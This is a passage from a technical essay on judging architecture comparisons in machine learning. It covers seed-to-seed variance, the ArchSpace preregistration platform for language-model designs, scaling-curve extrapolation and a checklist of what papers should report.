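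The interval has to reflect the number of independent repetitions, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. *Who Moved the Frontier?* covers 26 runs of eight recipes, but the recipes share the same few seeds. Its intervals therefore treat each seed as one block, and most use only three blocks.

### When architecture matters far more than the seed

Tuggener and colleagues also tested whether random variation in training could explain the differences among their 500 networks. They picked one network slightly better than average and one slightly worse, with error rates of 11.9% and 14.5% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and trained each from scratch 250 times. The two sets of scores barely overlapped. They concluded that architecture has a much greater effect than random variation in training.

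This is true for their 500 networks, which they drew at random from a very broad family. The networks needed similar amounts of computation, but their depth, width and other dimensions varied freely in each of four stages. The middle half had error rates from 11.5% to 15.5%. By contrast, published comparisons usually involve two already refined designs, and one is often a small modification of the other.

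Gaps of that kind are closer in size to the variation between seeds. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If seeds caused similar variation in both experiments, the 2.6-point gap between the two random networks was about 11 standard deviations. A half-point gap, which Picard notes can come from ordinary seeds, would be about two.

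### ArchSpace

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, launched in November 2026, that turns much of this procedure into shared rules. Anyone with a new language-model architecture is asked to post a proposal with the baseline and test plan before running the experiments. The results then go up for public review with the code, configurations, training logs, failed trials and search choices. Approved designs can become baselines for later proposals.

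The first phase tests the claim that a design is better across scales. Contributors train models at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, and fit a curve of loss against compute. They choose among three levels of re-tuning:

| Setting | What the new design reuses from the baseline | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size | 5 |
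| 2 | Learning rate and batch size | 20 to 30 |
| 3 | Nothing, apart from a starting point for the search | 320 to 480 with the suggested grid |

Setting 1 tests a design at fixed settings, and Setting 3 tests it with full tuning. The five runs of Setting 1 take about 1.4 × 10^20 operations in total, and Setting 3 takes at least 64 times as many.

The platform's two starting baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, both had learning rate and batch size tuned at every model size and budget. Qwen3.5 mixes Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention, and OLMo3 mixes ordinary attention with layers that see only the last 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5 had the lower loss at all five budgets, by 0.032 to 0.049 nats, so the architectural difference survived tuning on both sides. Extrapolating the fitted curves to ten times more compute shrinks its lead to 0.002 nats. Predictions for larger models were off by up to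 0.012 nats, so the curves can't show which design would lead at that scale.

In the second phase, contributors train a model with about 1 billion weights on 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion more in long sequences, and test it on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues compare models only after the learning rate has finished falling. In their search over 11 recipes, the recipe that ranked first before the learning rate fell ended up last, and the one that ranked eighth ended up first. The recipe with the lowest loss also differed from the one with the best average benchmark score.

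The workflow as described doesn't require repeated seeds. Testing at five budgets gives some protection, since an equally good design would win at all five by luck only about 3% of the time. But a gain of 0.005 nats would be hard to distinguish from errors in the fitted curves, which are about as large.

### What one large run can show

The search for the billion-weight recipe took 1.6 × 10^22 operations, and one run with the finished recipe takes about 1.5 × 10^21. Many groups have enough compute for one such run at most. With that run they can report the score their design reached with a particular recipe, but they can't credit the score to the architecture.

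They can, however, start with small models, which need little compute. Training both designs at several small sizes, with tuning and a few seeds for each, shows whether the gain is real and how it changes with size. The group can use that trend to write down a predicted loss for the large model before training it, then test the prediction with the large run. Wang and colleagues did this with their fitted curves, and their predictions were within 0.5% for four models, one of them at about ten times the largest budget they had fitted.

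A group with only one large run of each design can use the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, from a similar set-up to set the smallest gap it will trust. If the designs are equally good, two single runs differ by more than 2.77σ only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.010 nats when σ is 0.0036 and 0.023 nats when σ is 0.0082.

Some objections to requiring several seeds are sound. Repeating a run that takes most of a group's annual budget is a poor use of money if the gain is twenty times any plausible noise. Compute may also be better used to tune both the baseline and the new method. Runs at other sizes or on other datasets test both whether a gain was luck and whether it generalises, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did for bracket pretraining in 12 combinations. Google adds that people improving a working system should not demand complete certainty, and should usually adopt a change that beats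 the baseline after allowing for noise, if it is worth the added complexity.

The argument that noise is negligible at a given scale is weaker when nobody has measured the noise at that scale. The cost of extra runs also doesn't justify claiming a 0.005-nat gain from one run of each model. A group that can't afford more runs can report the result as tentative.

### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison if the paper gives the following:

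- The claim, with the datasets, model sizes and compute budgets it covers.
- For each model, the search ranges, the search method, the number of trials and the number that failed. A curve of expected best score against trials is better still.
- How many variants of the new design the researchers tried, so that readers can correct for picking the best one.
- The number of final runs and what changed between them. Abu Ayyash does this well for the 5.5-million-weight model, where five seeds changed the starting weights and the data order stayed fixed. That sweep also showed that seed 42, used in the earlier experiments, was the worst of the five.
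- The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, as Picard recommends, or simply every score.
- The difference between the models with its interval, and whether the runs were paired.
- Loss and task scores from the end of training, with the same evaluation code for both models.
- Which baseline numbers come from other papers.
- When the researchers first used the test set, and how often.
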